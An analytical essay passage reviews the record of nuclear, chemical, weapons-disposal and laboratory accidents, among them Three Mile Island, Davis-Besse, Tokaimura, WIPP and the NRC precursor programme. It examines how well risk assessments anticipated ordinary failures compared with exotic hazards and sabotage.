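Critics attacked these figures, and in 1977 the NRC set up an independent committee under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the committee recommended wider use of event trees but sharply criticized how the WASH-1400 team had used them. It called the stated error ranges "greatly understated", and blamed thin data, poor statistics and the difficulty of quantifying failures with a common cause. It also wasn't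 convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little risk as WASH-1400 claimed.

However, some of WASH-1400's assumptions were too pessimistic. For example, it gave operators little credit for improvising during an accident. Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the errors in the two directions cancelled out, and did not conclude that reactors were more dangerous than the study had estimated. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on earlier reviews for the electricity industry's research institute, argued that WASH-1400 had most likely overestimated the average risk by a factor of 12. But it also estimated that the study's error ranges were 13 times too narrow. The study's defenders and critics therefore agreed that its analysts had been overconfident, even though they disagreed about whether the analysts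 had been too optimistic.

WASH-1400 concluded that transients, small leaks and human error contributed substantially to reactor risk. In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues reported that the NRC's research and regulatory staff had not adjusted their priorities enough to reflect this.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island lost its feedwater and a relief valve stuck open. The operators cut back the injection of cooling water and did not find the stuck valve in time. The water level fell below the top of the fuel, and about half the core melted.

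The analysts had foreseen the type of accident that happened at Three Mile Island, but not the particular combination of failures. According to a later NRC history, WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and operator error as significant contributors to a meltdown, and the accident restored the study's reputation. For the study, Rasmussen's team had examined two plants in detail, neither built by Babcock & Wilcox, the company that made the Three Mile Island reactor. Risk analysts at the time also mostly considered operators who forgot a step, and paid less attention to operators who confidently did the wrong thing.

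An incident at another plant had given a closer warning of the Three Mile Island accident than WASH-1400 did. In September 1977, a relief valve at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, opened nine times and then stuck open. Operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was at low power and they found the stuck valve in about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that another crew might repeat the mistake at higher power, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

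Only part of this was a failure of prediction. WASH-1400 covered small leaks and didn't dismiss them, but the people who could have acted on its findings gave them too little weight. The study may also have underestimated the overall rate of core melts. With 50 to 70 US reactors running during the three and a half years from its publication to the accident, its estimate implied about a 1% chance of a core melt in that time. A single accident can't establish a rate, but it is some evidence that the estimate was too low.

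### Browns Ferry, Davis-Besse and Fukushima

Three other cases test different assumptions. The table answers the first three of the four questions for each case, along with Three Mile Island.

| Accident or near miss | What started it? | Did anyone act against the operator's intent? | Which barrier was absent or had decayed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry, Alabama, 1975 | An engineer used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to a wall seal | No | Cables for separate safety systems ran close together, so one fire disabled them all |
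| Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, 1979 | The feedwater stopped and a relief valve stuck open | No | The operators switched off emergency cooling that worked |
| Davis-Besse, Ohio, 2002 | Water containing boric acid leaked through cracks and corroded the reactor vessel's lid | Nobody meant to damage the plant, but the company later admitted misleading the NRC about its inspections | Staff had not inspected and cleaned the lid properly for years |
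| Fukushima Daiichi, Japan, 2011 | An earthquake cut off the grid and a tsunami flooded the site | No | The sea defences were too low, and most backup generators and switchgear were in basements |

The fourth question, whether anyone had identified the accident path in advance, is harder to answer. At Browns Ferry, workers using candles had started small fires before, including one two days earlier, and had put them out. They knew about the fire hazard, but nobody had worked out what a fire in those cables would do. The fire disabled all of the first reactor's emergency cooling systems, and the crew kept the core covered with pumps meant for other purposes. Lewis and colleagues cited this as their example of the human adaptability that WASH-1400 had failed to credit. The fire also shows that the study's critics were right to worry about fires.

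The NRC had already identified most of the steps that led to the damage at Davis-Besse. Engineers had known since the 1980s that boric acid could eat through the kind of steel used in the reactor vessel's lid. In 2001 the NRC warned plant owners about cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid, but it let Davis-Besse keep running until February 2002 before the plant inspected its nozzles. Workers then found that the acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel, down to a lining less than a centimetre thick.

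Two further faults made this worse. Debris could have clogged the system that recirculates leaked water, and the high-pressure pumps could have failed while pumping that water. If the lining had burst, the plant would have needed both the recirculation system and the pumps. An analyst who assessed each fault separately would have missed much of the danger. The event tree illustrated the same error in combining risks.

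Fukushima's designers originally assumed a tsunami of about 3 metres, based on waves from the 1960 earthquake in Chile. The plant's owner, TEPCO, raised the assumption to 5.7 metres in 2002. In 2008 its engineers calculated that an earthquake closer to the plant could produce a wave of up to 15.7 metres. Managers asked for more study and did not build new defences, and TEPCO reported the figure to the regulator only four days before the disaster. The flood reached about 15 metres in places. The ordinary failure was that managers put off a decision for three years. But the hazard they gave too little weight was a dramatic one, so this case doesn't fit the idea that planners are preoccupied with dramatic scenarios.

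In all four cases, someone had already identified an important part of the path to failure, but four well-known failures can't show how often risk analysts are right.

### The precursor programme

The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor Program offers the best systematic comparison available, because it starts from plants' routine reports rather than from disasters. If something has upset the plant, such as a loss of power from the grid, analysts calculate the probability of core damage given that event. If they find only a degraded condition, such as a broken backup pump, they calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. For example, if the risk over a year is normally 20 in a million but 50 in a million with the pump broken, the broken pump added 30 in a million to the risk.

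The programme counts an event as a precursor if the chance of core damage was at least one in a million, and calls it "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000. *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* (Reyes, 2005) lists the significant precursors since 1969. Three Mile Island scores 1 because its core was damaged. The next three are the Browns Ferry fire at 20%, a 1978 incident at Rancho Seco in California at 10% and the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 at 7%. At Rancho Seco, faulty instruments made operators think that a steam generator held enough water when it was drying out. Babcock & Wilcox had built that reactor too, so two of the worst near misses on record occurred at its reactors in the 18 months before Three Mile Island. The programme did not exist yet, so nobody had these scores at the time.

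Reyes reported that 68% of precursors from 1993 to 2004 were degraded conditions found during a test, an inspection or an engineering review, rather than sudden events. The share partly reflects the programme's rules, because analysts have excluded routine shutdowns without complications since 1988. The NRC's *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program*, which covers 2003 to 2012, reports that 27% of precursors involved a condition that had existed for at least ten years. Of those, 42% dated from the plant's construction. Faults from construction aren't drift, because the plant never matched its safety analysis. A threat model that covers only what might go wrong from now on would miss them.

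The same review discusses seven important precursors from 2010 to 2012. NRC staff found that the risk in many of the most serious events came from equipment failures and human errors that made an expected disturbance worse. In all seven, weaknesses in the plant's system for correcting known problems contributed. At the Robinson plant in South Carolina in 2010, an electrical fault started a fire and shut down the reactor. The crew then reset a relay before isolating the fault, which started a second fire. The reviewers judged that neither the fire nor the minor equipment failures should have been very dangerous alone, but poor work by the operators raised the risk considerably.

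More recent results are similar, but with fewer incidents. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counted 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. Two losses of grid power account for about 65% of the combined risk. Among precursors where inspectors found a fault with a large effect on risk, the most common causes were inadequate procedures and ineffective programmes for correcting problems. These causes support the view that routine work matters, and the low count suggests that an industry can reduce such failures if it keeps looking for them.

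### How much the risk models had left out

A precursor can also show whether the plant's risk model included the failure. Reyes reported that most precursors matched combinations of failures that the models already contained. But about 26% of precursors from 1993 to 2004 involved a starting event or a type of failure that the plant's model did not explicitly include.

The omitted failures were often mundane. At Oconee in South Carolina, someone had calibrated water-level gauges incorrectly, so operators would never have seen the reading at which they were supposed to switch to another water source. At LaSalle in Illinois, concrete sealant that workers had injected into a tunnel fouled the cooling water. The 26% figure overstates how many separate problems were omitted, because the programme counts a problem once for each reactor it affects, and about a quarter of the omitted cases were cracks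 of the kind found at Davis-Besse.

The omissions look more serious when weighted by risk. Reyes used an index that adds up the scores and counts a lasting fault in every year it existed. Four precursors, one for each of the two reactors at Point Beach in Wisconsin and at Cook in Michigan, made up 47% of the index for 1993 to 2004. At Point Beach, a loss of compressed air could have disabled every backup feedwater pump at once. At Cook, a burst high-pressure pipe in the turbine building could have damaged several safety systems. The plants' models included neither problem. The three significant precursors of the period made up another 27%, and the models had omitted two of them. Failures missing from the models therefore account for roughly two-thirds of the index.

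These omissions are compatible with another of the programme's findings, reported by both Reyes and the 2003 to 2012 review, that the index agreed with PRA estimates to within an order of magnitude. A model that leaves out two-thirds of the risk gives a total about three times too low, which is still within an order of magnitude. Pessimistic assumptions elsewhere may also offset the omissions. A plant's model can therefore give a reasonable total and still be a poor guide to which faults to fix first.

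The agreement is also partly circular. Analysts use PRA models to calculate the probability that a near miss would have become a meltdown, so an error shared by those models and the plants' own models would affect both sides of the comparison.

The two-thirds figure also warrants caution because it depends on a handful of incidents. A model may also cover a failure indirectly by including its effects under another heading, and Reyes noted that an omitted precursor does not necessarily need its own entry. The 2003 to 2012 review instead checked whether the latest incidents revealed any gap in the industry's PRA standards, and found none. That test is easier to pass, since good standards don't guarantee that a plant's model includes a particular valve.

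### Why no large pipe has broken

No large cooling pipe of the kind that early designers worried about has ever broken at a US commercial reactor. The pipes may have held because the designers' worry led them to choose tough materials and require regular inspections, so the lack of breaks doesn't necessarily mean that they prepared for the wrong accident. An accident that people work hard to prevent will be rare in the record even if it was a serious danger to begin with. This selection effect makes ordinary failures look relatively more important.

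Emergency cooling can protect the core after a pipe breaks, but it does not prevent the break, so it cannot explain why the operating record contains no broken pipes. Either such breaks were always unlikely, or good materials and inspections prevented them.

Pipes outside the reactor's main cooling circuit provide a rough comparison. In 1986 a large feedwater pipe burst at the Surry plant in Virginia and killed four workers. In 2004 a similar pipe burst at Mihama in Japan and killed five. Flowing water had gradually thinned the walls of both pipes, and nobody had checked the failed section at Mihama since the plant opened in 1976. These accidents suggest that inspection prevents breaks, although the main cooling pipes also differ in material and in the water they carry.

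Precursor data partly avoid the selection effect because they include failures that later barriers stopped from causing harm. If large pipes often broke but emergency cooling always worked, there would be many precursors but no meltdowns. Serious cracks in those pipes could also be recorded as degraded conditions before anything broke. Precursor data can't reveal a danger that good design has removed completely or a fault that nobody has found yet, and some conditions went unnoticed for decades.

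The programme also leaves out deliberate threats. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) states that its analysts do not evaluate security-related event reports. Precursors can therefore show that faulty pumps and poor procedures deserve more attention relative to a sudden pipe break, but they can't show how any of these compares with sabotage.

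## Accident investigations at nuclear fuel, waste and weapons plants

Plants that make reactor fuel, recover plutonium or store nuclear waste do a lot of ordinary chemistry. Workers dissolve metal in acid, extract the useful material with solvents, and put the leftovers into tanks and drums. If analysts at nuclear sites focus on radiation and neglect chemistry, the accidents at these plants should show it. Six of the best-known happened between 1957 and 2014. Investigators blamed none of them on sabotage, and only one involved a nuclear chain reaction.

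### Four chemical accidents

At the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals, near the town of Kyshtym, the Soviet Union kept liquid waste in underground steel tanks. Radioactive decay heated the waste, so the designers relied on water to cool it and instruments to warn of overheating. By September 1957 the cooling of one tank had failed, and its instruments did not show how hot the waste was getting. The liquid boiled away and left an explosive mixture of dry sodium nitrate and acetate. On 29 September the tank blew up with a force usually estimated at 70 to 100 tonnes of TNT. The authorities evacuated about 10,000 people over the next two years. A Soviet commission blamed the failed cooling and poor monitoring, but the government did not acknowledge the accident until 1989, so engineers elsewhere had little chance to learn from it.

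The January 1986 accident at Sequoyah Fuels in Oklahoma began with a weighing error. Workers were filling a steel cylinder with uranium hexafluoride, a compound used in making reactor fuel. It expands by more than a third when it melts, so the plant's safety depended on a weight limit that left room in the cylinder. The cart under this cylinder was not fully on the scale, so the workers put in too much. When they noticed, they violated company procedures by heating the cylinder to remove some of the contents, and the expanding liquid burst it. The escaping hexafluoride reacted with moisture in the air to form hydrogen fluoride, a corrosive gas that killed one worker. NRC investigators also found that the company had never designed its filling station for a cylinder that large.

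On 6 April 1993, workers at Tomsk-7, a closed city in Siberia, added strong nitric acid to a tank of uranium solution. The process was designed for a tank that held very little organic solvent and whose contents were kept mixed by compressed air. But solvent had collected in a layer on top, and the workers did not run the air properly. The acid reacted with the solvent and produced gas faster than the vent could release it. The tank burst, and the escaped gas then exploded and wrecked part of the building. Nobody died, but radioactive material spread over more than 100 square kilometres, most of it forest. Investigators mainly blamed the lack of air mixing and the unexpected amount of solvent.

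On 14 May 1997, a tank exploded at Hanford's Plutonium Reclamation Facility in Washington state. It contained a solution of hydroxylamine nitrate and nitric acid, with no plutonium, that staff had mixed in 1993 for a restart that never took place. Managers treated the solution as harmless, which it was while dilute. Over four years, water evaporated until the chemicals were concentrated enough to react on their own. The explosion blew the lid off the tank and damaged the room, which was empty at the time. Government investigators found that managers had not reassessed the stored chemicals once the plant was idle.

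### The drum that burst underground

The US Department of Energy buries plutonium-contaminated waste from weapons work at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a repository about 650 metres down in a salt bed in New Mexico. Staff at WIPP do not open the drums they receive, so the plant's safety analysis depended on the packing sites to keep out anything that could ignite or react.

One of those sites was Los Alamos National Laboratory, where workers were repacking old nitrate salts. They added cat litter to soak up liquid, as nuclear laboratories had done for years. The usual litter is clay, which doesn't burn, but KPBS (2015) reported that workers had apparently switched to Swheat Scoop, an organic brand made from wheat. By then, the laboratory's written procedure called for an organic absorbent. One unconfirmed explanation is that someone heard "inorganic" and wrote "an organic". The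 laboratory's reviewers let the instruction through, and workers who followed it were mixing a fuel with an oxidiser.

The accident then developed slowly:

1. Workers closed drum 68660 in early December 2013, and the laboratory sent it to WIPP.
2. The contents began to react and heat up. Later experiments showed that mixtures of nitrate salt, the litter, nitric acid and oxalate can heat themselves at temperatures below 100°C.
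3. On 14 February 2014, about 70 days after packing, the reaction ran away and the drum burst.
4. An air monitor set off an alarm and the ventilation switched to filters, but some contaminated air leaked past them and reached the surface.

According to the Department of Energy's *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP)* (2015), 21 people tested positive for low levels of internal contamination, and monitoring detected traces of plutonium and americium offsite. The repository took no new waste for almost three years.

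Investigators examined the burst drum and the release to the surface separately and found different causes. A technical team set up by the Department of Energy (2015) concluded that the contents of this one drum were chemically incompatible. The Department of Energy's *Phase II Accident Investigation Board Briefing* (2015) attributes the escape of radioactive material from the mine to flaws in the ventilation system, made worse by a decline in WIPP's safety programmes and safety culture, which also delayed the response. Better packing at Los Alamos would have prevented the burst, but a tighter ventilation system would have kept nearly all of the contamination underground whatever caused the burst.

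Los Alamos had packed several hundred other drums of nitrate salts with organic litter, and none of them burst. A manager who judged the practice by its results would have found it safe, and so would an analyst who looked only at injuries, since nobody received a large dose even in February 2014. The main damage was the closure, which shows that an accident can be mild by the measure a plant's safety analysis uses and still be a disaster for the organisation.

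### Tokaimura

A nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, or goes critical, when each splitting atom causes on average at least one more to split. Whether a uranium solution goes critical depends on its shape as well as its quantity, because more neutrons escape from a narrow column than from a wide tank before they can split another atom.

JCO, a Japanese company, ran a small fuel plant in Tokaimura. In September 1999, three workers there were preparing a uranium solution for an experimental reactor. The uranium was enriched to 18.8%, whereas JCO's main production lines handled 5% or less, and the company used the building where they worked only for occasional special jobs. The licence limited each batch to 2.4 kg of uranium and required workers to dissolve it in a dedicated vessel and store the solution in narrow columns.

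The plant departed from its licensed procedure in stages. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) recounts that JCO instructed workers, in its own procedure, to dissolve the uranium in open steel buckets, which saved about an hour. The company had therefore broken the terms of its licence before the workers did anything wrong. The workers then skipped the columns as well. The tap under the columns was only about 10 cm above the floor, which made it awkward to fill the bottles. A precipitation tank elsewhere in the building was 45 cm wide, but it was easier to fill from and had a stirrer to mix the batches.

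On 29 September the workers poured four batches into the tank by hand, one man holding a funnel while another tipped in the solution. They added two more the next morning. At about 10:35, near the end of the seventh batch, the tank went critical. It held about 45 litres of solution, which would have been less than 30 cm deep. McLaughlin and colleagues point out that the same volume would have been far from critical in the storage columns.

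The reaction lasted almost 20 hours. A jacket of cooling water surrounded the lower half of the tank and reflected neutrons back into the solution. Teams of three worked in short turns to limit their doses. They opened the pipes outside the building and then forced the water out with argon gas. The two men who had been pouring died 82 and 210 days later. About 200 residents left their homes, and officials told everyone within 10 km to stay indoors. The World Nuclear Association's *Tokaimura Criticality Accident 1999* counts 119 people who received more than one millisievert, but only the three workers exceeded the permitted dose.

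JCO was unprepared for a criticality accident because the company and the government had agreed in the licence that one was not credible. The plant had ordinary radiation alarms but no criticality alarm system, and experts had to bring neutron detectors from other sites. The batch limit and the narrow columns show that somebody had thought carefully about criticality, and they probably made an accident close to impossible for workers who used them. But the judgement that an accident was not credible depended on workers following the licence, and nobody withdrew it after they gradually stopped doing so.

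Japan's official inquiry, whose summary the NRC holds in a provisional translation, traced the accident to the overfilled tank but also faulted JCO's management and the government's supervision. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, sent three experts to the site two weeks later and attributed the accident to human error and serious breaches of safety principles. That finding is accurate, but it is easy to read as blaming the workers, who did not understand why the tank's shape mattered and whose employer had already taught them that the authorised steps were optional.

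Financial pressure may explain part of the drift. Nuclear Engineering International's *Taking toll at Tokai Mura* reports that JCO's revenue fell by about 48% between 1993 and 1998, as Japanese power companies looked abroad for cheaper fuel. JCO simplified its procedures in the same years. This fits Jens Rasmussen's theory that cost pressure pushes organisations towards accidents, although the timing alone doesn't prove that the fall in revenue led JCO to simplify its procedures.

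Gill (2022), in *The development of safety culture in the nuclear industry*, finds that people at Tokaimura, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima believed a major accident could not happen. That is plausible, but people at many plants that never had an accident presumably believed it too.

### Twenty-two criticality accidents

McLaughlin and colleagues' account of Tokaimura is part of Los Alamos report LA-13638. They tried to list every criticality accident in fuel and weapons processing in Russia, the United States, Britain and Japan, including 13 in Russia that outsiders knew little about, so the report is better evidence than a handful of famous cases. They treated 38 accidents in reactors and experiments separately, because the staff there bring material close to criticality on purpose.

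The report lists 22 process accidents, which killed nine people. Twenty-one involved solutions or slurries and one involved metal. None involved powder, and none happened while material was in storage or transport. Solutions account for so many of the accidents partly because the hydrogen in water slows neutrons, which makes them better at splitting atoms. The first accident on the list, at Mayak in 1953, needed about 0.8 kg of plutonium in solution, while the one metal accident needed about 10 kg. Liquids also flow into places where nobody intended them to be. The report doesn't give the amount of work done with each material, so the 21 accidents can't be converted into a rate.

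On causes, the report gives two zeros and a vague "several":

- McLaughlin and colleagues attribute no accident solely to equipment failure.
- They attribute none to faulty calculations by the criticality analyst.
- They call failure to follow procedures a major contributor to "several" accidents, without giving a number.

The report attributes no accidents to equipment failure alone, but this is weak evidence that equipment mattered little. It also concludes that every accident had more than one cause, so hardly any could be due to equipment alone. McLaughlin and colleagues also judge that equipment failure was at most a minor factor in all 22 accidents, though they admit that drawing lessons was "necessarily subjective" because the records seldom showed what the operators had been thinking.

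A 1978 accident at a fuel reprocessing plant in Idaho shows how hard it is to sort accidents by cause, because it began with an equipment failure but there were several chances to catch it. A leaking valve let water dilute the aluminium nitrate that helped keep uranium from building up in a column. The recorder that should have revealed the leak had run out of paper weeks earlier, and an alarm shown on the plant's drawings did not exist. The operators were using an old procedure that left out a sampling step, and many experienced staff had left. The uranium in the column rose from its normal level of less than 1 kg to about 10 kg.

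The plant's analysts had foreseen most of this. Their 1974 safety analysis identified the danger of diluting the chemical, but wrongly assumed that an accident would also require its flow to stop. McLaughlin and colleagues say the analysts had concentrated too much on the physics of criticality and too little on risk. No accident came from a faulty calculation, but this one came partly from that assumption about how the plant could fail. A threat model is more likely to contain a mistake of this kind than a calculation error.

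A fuel plant in Novosibirsk had a similar accident in 1997. Designers had calculated that two thin, flat tanks would need more than 100 kg of uranium-235 to go critical, but the tanks went critical with about 17 kg. Uranium had been settling in them for years, and their walls had bulged, so that tanks designed to be 100 mm thick measured 132 mm in places. The plant had also switched from 36% to 90% enriched uranium without consulting the regulator. A year earlier, staff had found 5.5 kg of solid uranium oxide in a vessel upstream but had not checked the tanks for more. The calculation may have been right for the original design, but nobody had checked whether it applied to the tanks in their actual condition.

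The one metal accident happened at the Siberian Chemical Combine in 1978. The plant's containers could hold more than a critical mass of plutonium, and managers wrongly assumed that skilled, disciplined workers would not exceed the general limit by more than double. One worker, in a hurry, asked a colleague to help move some ingots, gave the instructions orally and did not check the result. Four ingots went into a container that was supposed to hold one. The worker saw a flash of light and later lost both hands and forearms.

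LA-13638 gives only limited support to the idea of chemical-style accidents. McLaughlin and colleagues attribute at least four of its 22 accidents to obscure process conditions and unplanned chemistry. Many of the others began with mundane mistakes, such as a wrong log entry or a misheard telephone message about a sample. However, the report includes only accidents that ended in a chain reaction. It can therefore show that ordinary work leads to this exotic hazard, but not whether chemical hazards did more harm than nuclear ones.

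### Unknown, dismissed or mismanaged

An accident can surprise an analyst for three reasons: nobody knew about the hazard, people knew about it but thought an accident was not credible, or people knew about it and managed it badly. Most of the six cases belong to the third group.

| Accident | What people knew beforehand | Status of the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym, 1957 | The waste produced heat and needed cooling | Known, poorly managed |
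| Sequoyah Fuels, 1986 | Heating an overfilled cylinder could burst it | Known, poorly managed |
| Tomsk-7, 1993 | Reactions between nitric acid and similar solvents had caused explosions at US plants in 1953 and 1975 | Known, but the conditions for it were misjudged |
| Hanford, 1997 | Hydroxylamine nitrate had reacted violently at US nuclear sites before | Known, poorly managed |
| Tokaimura, 1999 | An earlier edition of the Los Alamos report had described eight process accidents | Known, but judged incredible at this plant |
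| WIPP, 2014 | Nitrates can make organic material burn | Known in general, poorly managed |

McLaughlin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the 22 accidents they reviewed, none of which involved new physics. The people who understood a hazard were often not the people who chose the absorbent, approved the buckets or decided what to leave in a tank. Sequoyah Fuels had already forbidden the fatal step, so a longer list of hazards would have helped little there.

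In some of these cases, the hazard was only partly known beforehand, and hindsight makes that partial knowledge look like a clear warning. Any chemist could have said that wheat and nitrates are a bad combination. It was much less obvious that this particular mixture would start heating itself at the temperature of a salt mine and burst a drum within ten weeks, and it took experiments and computer models to explain it afterwards.

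Tokaimura also counts against the simplest version of the chemical-style claim, that nuclear analysts think too much about nuclear hazards. JCO and its regulator dismissed the risk of a chain reaction, so advice to spend less time on chain reactions and more on chemicals would have made matters worse. They overlooked an ordinary way that one could start, in which workers avoided a low tap by using a more convenient tank.

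The choice of cases limits these conclusions. These six accidents are well known because they killed people, spread contamination or embarrassed a government, and because they were investigated thoroughly. Five of the six were chemical, but that share can't be used to estimate how often accidents at nuclear plants are chemical. Writers also retell an explosion caused by cat litter more often than a routine leak because it makes a better story.

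### What regulators changed

Before the Sequoyah Fuels accident, the NRC had concentrated on radiation at fuel plants, and it was unclear which agency should deal with a toxic gas made from uranium. In 1988 the NRC and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates ordinary workplaces, agreed on which hazards each would cover. In 2000 the NRC required fuel plants that handle enriched uranium or plutonium to carry out an integrated safety analysis. They must list accident sequences involving radiation, criticality, fire and the chemicals that nuclear material can produce, such as hydrogen fluoride, and show that the worst of them are highly unlikely. A near-criticality at a General Electric fuel plant in North Carolina in 1991 did more to prompt the rule than Sequoyah Fuels did. The rule doesn't cover plants that process only natural uranium, such as Sequoyah Fuels.

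After Tokaimura, Japan revoked JCO's licence and introduced regular inspections of fuel plants. In the United States, NRC staff reviewed the official Japanese findings, concluded that existing American oversight would have prevented the deficiencies, and changed nothing. They were judging their own agency's oversight, and JCO's regulator would have been just as confident a month before the accident. LA-13638 also reports that when a worker was killed at Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, in 1964, no regulator had visited the plant in the 131 days since it opened. Still, the NRC staff have been right so far. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) dates the last criticality accident in the United States to 1978 and the last reported anywhere to Tokaimura.

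The Department of Energy began to require a chemical compatibility check before a site could send waste to WIPP. But in 2018 a chemical reaction blew the lids off four drums of radioactive sludge in Idaho before they had left the site.

Nobody can count the explosions that good analysis has prevented, but the record of criticality accidents gives a rough idea of what prevention can do. Around 1960, Russia and the United States each had about one a year, but from the mid-1960s the rate fell to about one every ten years. McLaughlin and colleagues credit specialist staff, better data and safer vessels. At the time of Russia's first accident, nearly all process vessels there had shapes that allowed a chain reaction, because those shapes gave the highest output. By 1968 the plants had replaced more than 95% of them. The American Nuclear Society also credits common standards and more rigorous hazard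 assessment. It is hard to say which of these changes mattered most. But Soviet plutonium production was still growing in the late 1960s, so a fall in output can't explain why accidents there became rarer.

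## Accident and sabotage records in other hazardous industries

Nuclear plants have had too few serious accidents to show how often routine work causes them, and the precursor programme excludes sabotage. Chemical companies, laboratories, airlines and telecom operators have larger records, some of which include attacks. In these records, the share of incidents that were deliberate can be very different from the share of harm those incidents caused, so both need to be checked. Attackers usually try to do as much damage as possible, while most slips do very little.

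### Reactive chemicals

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) examines accidents in which chemicals reacted out of control. The Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, found 167 serious incidents in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001. Forty-eight of them killed a total of 108 people.

Vessels used to carry out reactions on purpose accounted for only 25% of the equipment involved in runaway reactions, while storage tanks and other process equipment accounted for over 65%. In 36% of incidents, incompatible chemicals had come into contact. About 30% of incidents happened outside the chemical industry, at businesses that stored or used chemicals in bulk.

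Over 90% of the incidents involved hazards already described in public literature. This fits the nuclear fuel and waste accidents, where somebody usually understood the chemistry but the people doing the work did not apply it.

Regulators had also focused on the wrong chemicals. The federal workplace safety agency applied its strictest process rules to a list of chemicals, and it chose the reactive ones by a score from 0 to 4 for how unstable each substance is by itself. Only 10% of the incidents involved chemicals that scored 3 or 4. About 60% involved chemicals that had no score or a score of 0, which means "no special hazard". The scoring system was designed for emergency crews, and it didn't cover reactions between substances, except reactions with water. A threat model that rates an AI system's dangerous capabilities one at a time could have the same weakness.

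Companies may handle less of the most unstable chemicals, or handle them more carefully because of the rules, so the 10% figure doesn't show that these chemicals are safe. The Board had no figures for the amounts in use. It had even less evidence on causes, since only 20% of the incidents (about 33) had any account of causes and lessons. More than 60% of the incidents with some causal information involved poor identification or evaluation of hazards. A stricter test would compare each accident with the plant's earlier hazard study, but the records are too sparse for that.

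The Board's figures don't measure the share of incidents that were deliberate either, because the Board was looking for failures of chemical safety. The Congressional Research Service (2003) told Congress that neither of the US laws it had reviewed addressed chemical releases caused by terrorists, so the environmental regulator's authority over them was unclear. The laws had therefore required analysts of chemical plants to consider accidents but not attacks, the reverse of the mistake critics see in AI threat models. Congress authorised security rules for high-risk plants in 2006 but let them lapse in 2023.

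It can also be hard to tell an accident from sabotage. In April 2013, a fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, set off a store of ammonium nitrate and killed 15 people. Federal arson investigators announced in 2016 that the fire was deliberate, but others disputed this and nobody has been convicted. The Chemical Safety Board did not establish how the fire began, but it criticised the depot for keeping the fertiliser in wooden bins in a building without sprinklers, which was dangerous however the fire started.

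### Destroying chemical weapons

The US Army's programme to destroy its chemical weapons allows a closer comparison between predictions and events. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of Chemical Events at Army Chemical Agent Disposal Facilities* (2002) reviewed 81 incidents at the first two plants, on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific and at Tooele in Utah. The Army had published a quantitative risk assessment for Tooele in 1996.

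The National Research Council reports that, in that assessment, earthquakes made up 97.4% of the risk that disposal work would kill members of the public, and events that began inside the plant during processing made up 0.8%. But almost all the actual incidents began inside the plant during processing. Faulty procedures, design failures and wrong assumptions by operators contributed to nearly every incident the committee studied in depth. In one case, a wrongly reassembled strainer spilled about 540 litres of chemical agent inside the plant. In another, in May 2000, agent escaped through the exhaust stack at Tooele, and operators made matters worse because they had come to expect false alarms.

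These two sets of figures differ because they measure different things. All the incidents at the two plants together probably released less than a gram of agent into the open air. The earthquakes that worried the Army's analysts happen once in 1,000 years or less often, so one was very unlikely to occur in about 15 years of operation. The incidents therefore neither contradict nor confirm the estimate for earthquakes.

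The record does support another of the assessment's conclusions, that stored weapons were more dangerous to the public than the plants destroying them. In September 1993, workers at the Utah depot found that a container kept outdoors had leaked about 375 kg of mustard agent. The National Research Council calculated that this one leak was several hundred thousand times larger than all known releases from the plants. An analyst who counted incidents at the plants and tried to prevent them by slowing the destruction of the weapons could have increased the danger.

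The assessment estimated a chance of about one in seven that an accident with chemical agent would kill a worker over roughly seven years of disposal. Yet it contained very little analysis of human error, because its main purpose was to estimate risks to the public. It also left out ordinary industrial accidents, such as a lift truck crushing someone. An earlier committee had repeatedly complained of a "preoccupation with agent safety" at the expense of normal workplace safety. The National Research Council repeated the complaint and also doubted that every change to the original design had received a proper hazard study. This is good evidence that an exotic hazard can draw attention away from ordinary ones, although it concerns how managers ran the plants more than how analysts ranked the risks.

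Later incidents followed the same pattern. The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Process Safety Incidents at Other Chemical Demilitarization Sites* covers 121 further events, and poor procedures were the most frequent cause. Thirty-one happened while workers were handling waste and 22 during maintenance, compared with two while they were moving munitions.

The published risk assessment excluded sabotage, terrorism and war because other agencies were said to handle them. The 2002 committee suggested adding them. It expected any attacker to target the storage depots, which held far more chemical agent. Destroying the stockpile quickly would therefore reduce the risk from earthquakes, leaks and terrorists.

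### Laboratory infections and the anthrax letters

Laboratories that work with dangerous microbes have no global reporting system, so researchers have to rely on published accounts. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, *The Lancet Microbe*, 2024) reviewed journals and news reports. It found 309 people who had caught an infection in a laboratory, eight of whom died, and 16 pathogen escapes.

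Half of the 309 people had caught *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a cause of food poisoning. US health officials linked two outbreaks of it, totaling 150 cases, to clinical and teaching laboratories. Some students had worked without gloves or used the same pens and notebooks in the lab and at home. Even among accidents, the most common infection did not cause the most deaths. *Salmonella* Typhimurium killed one person, while meningitis bacteria killed three and plague killed two.

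A single accidental release can infect thousands of people. In the summer of 2019, a factory in Lanzhou, China, that made animal vaccines used out-of-date disinfectant to treat its waste gas. *Brucella* bacteria drifted out of the building, and more than 10,000 people later tested positive. The disinfectant was the safeguard against such a release, and because it had expired, the bacteria could escape without anyone disabling it.

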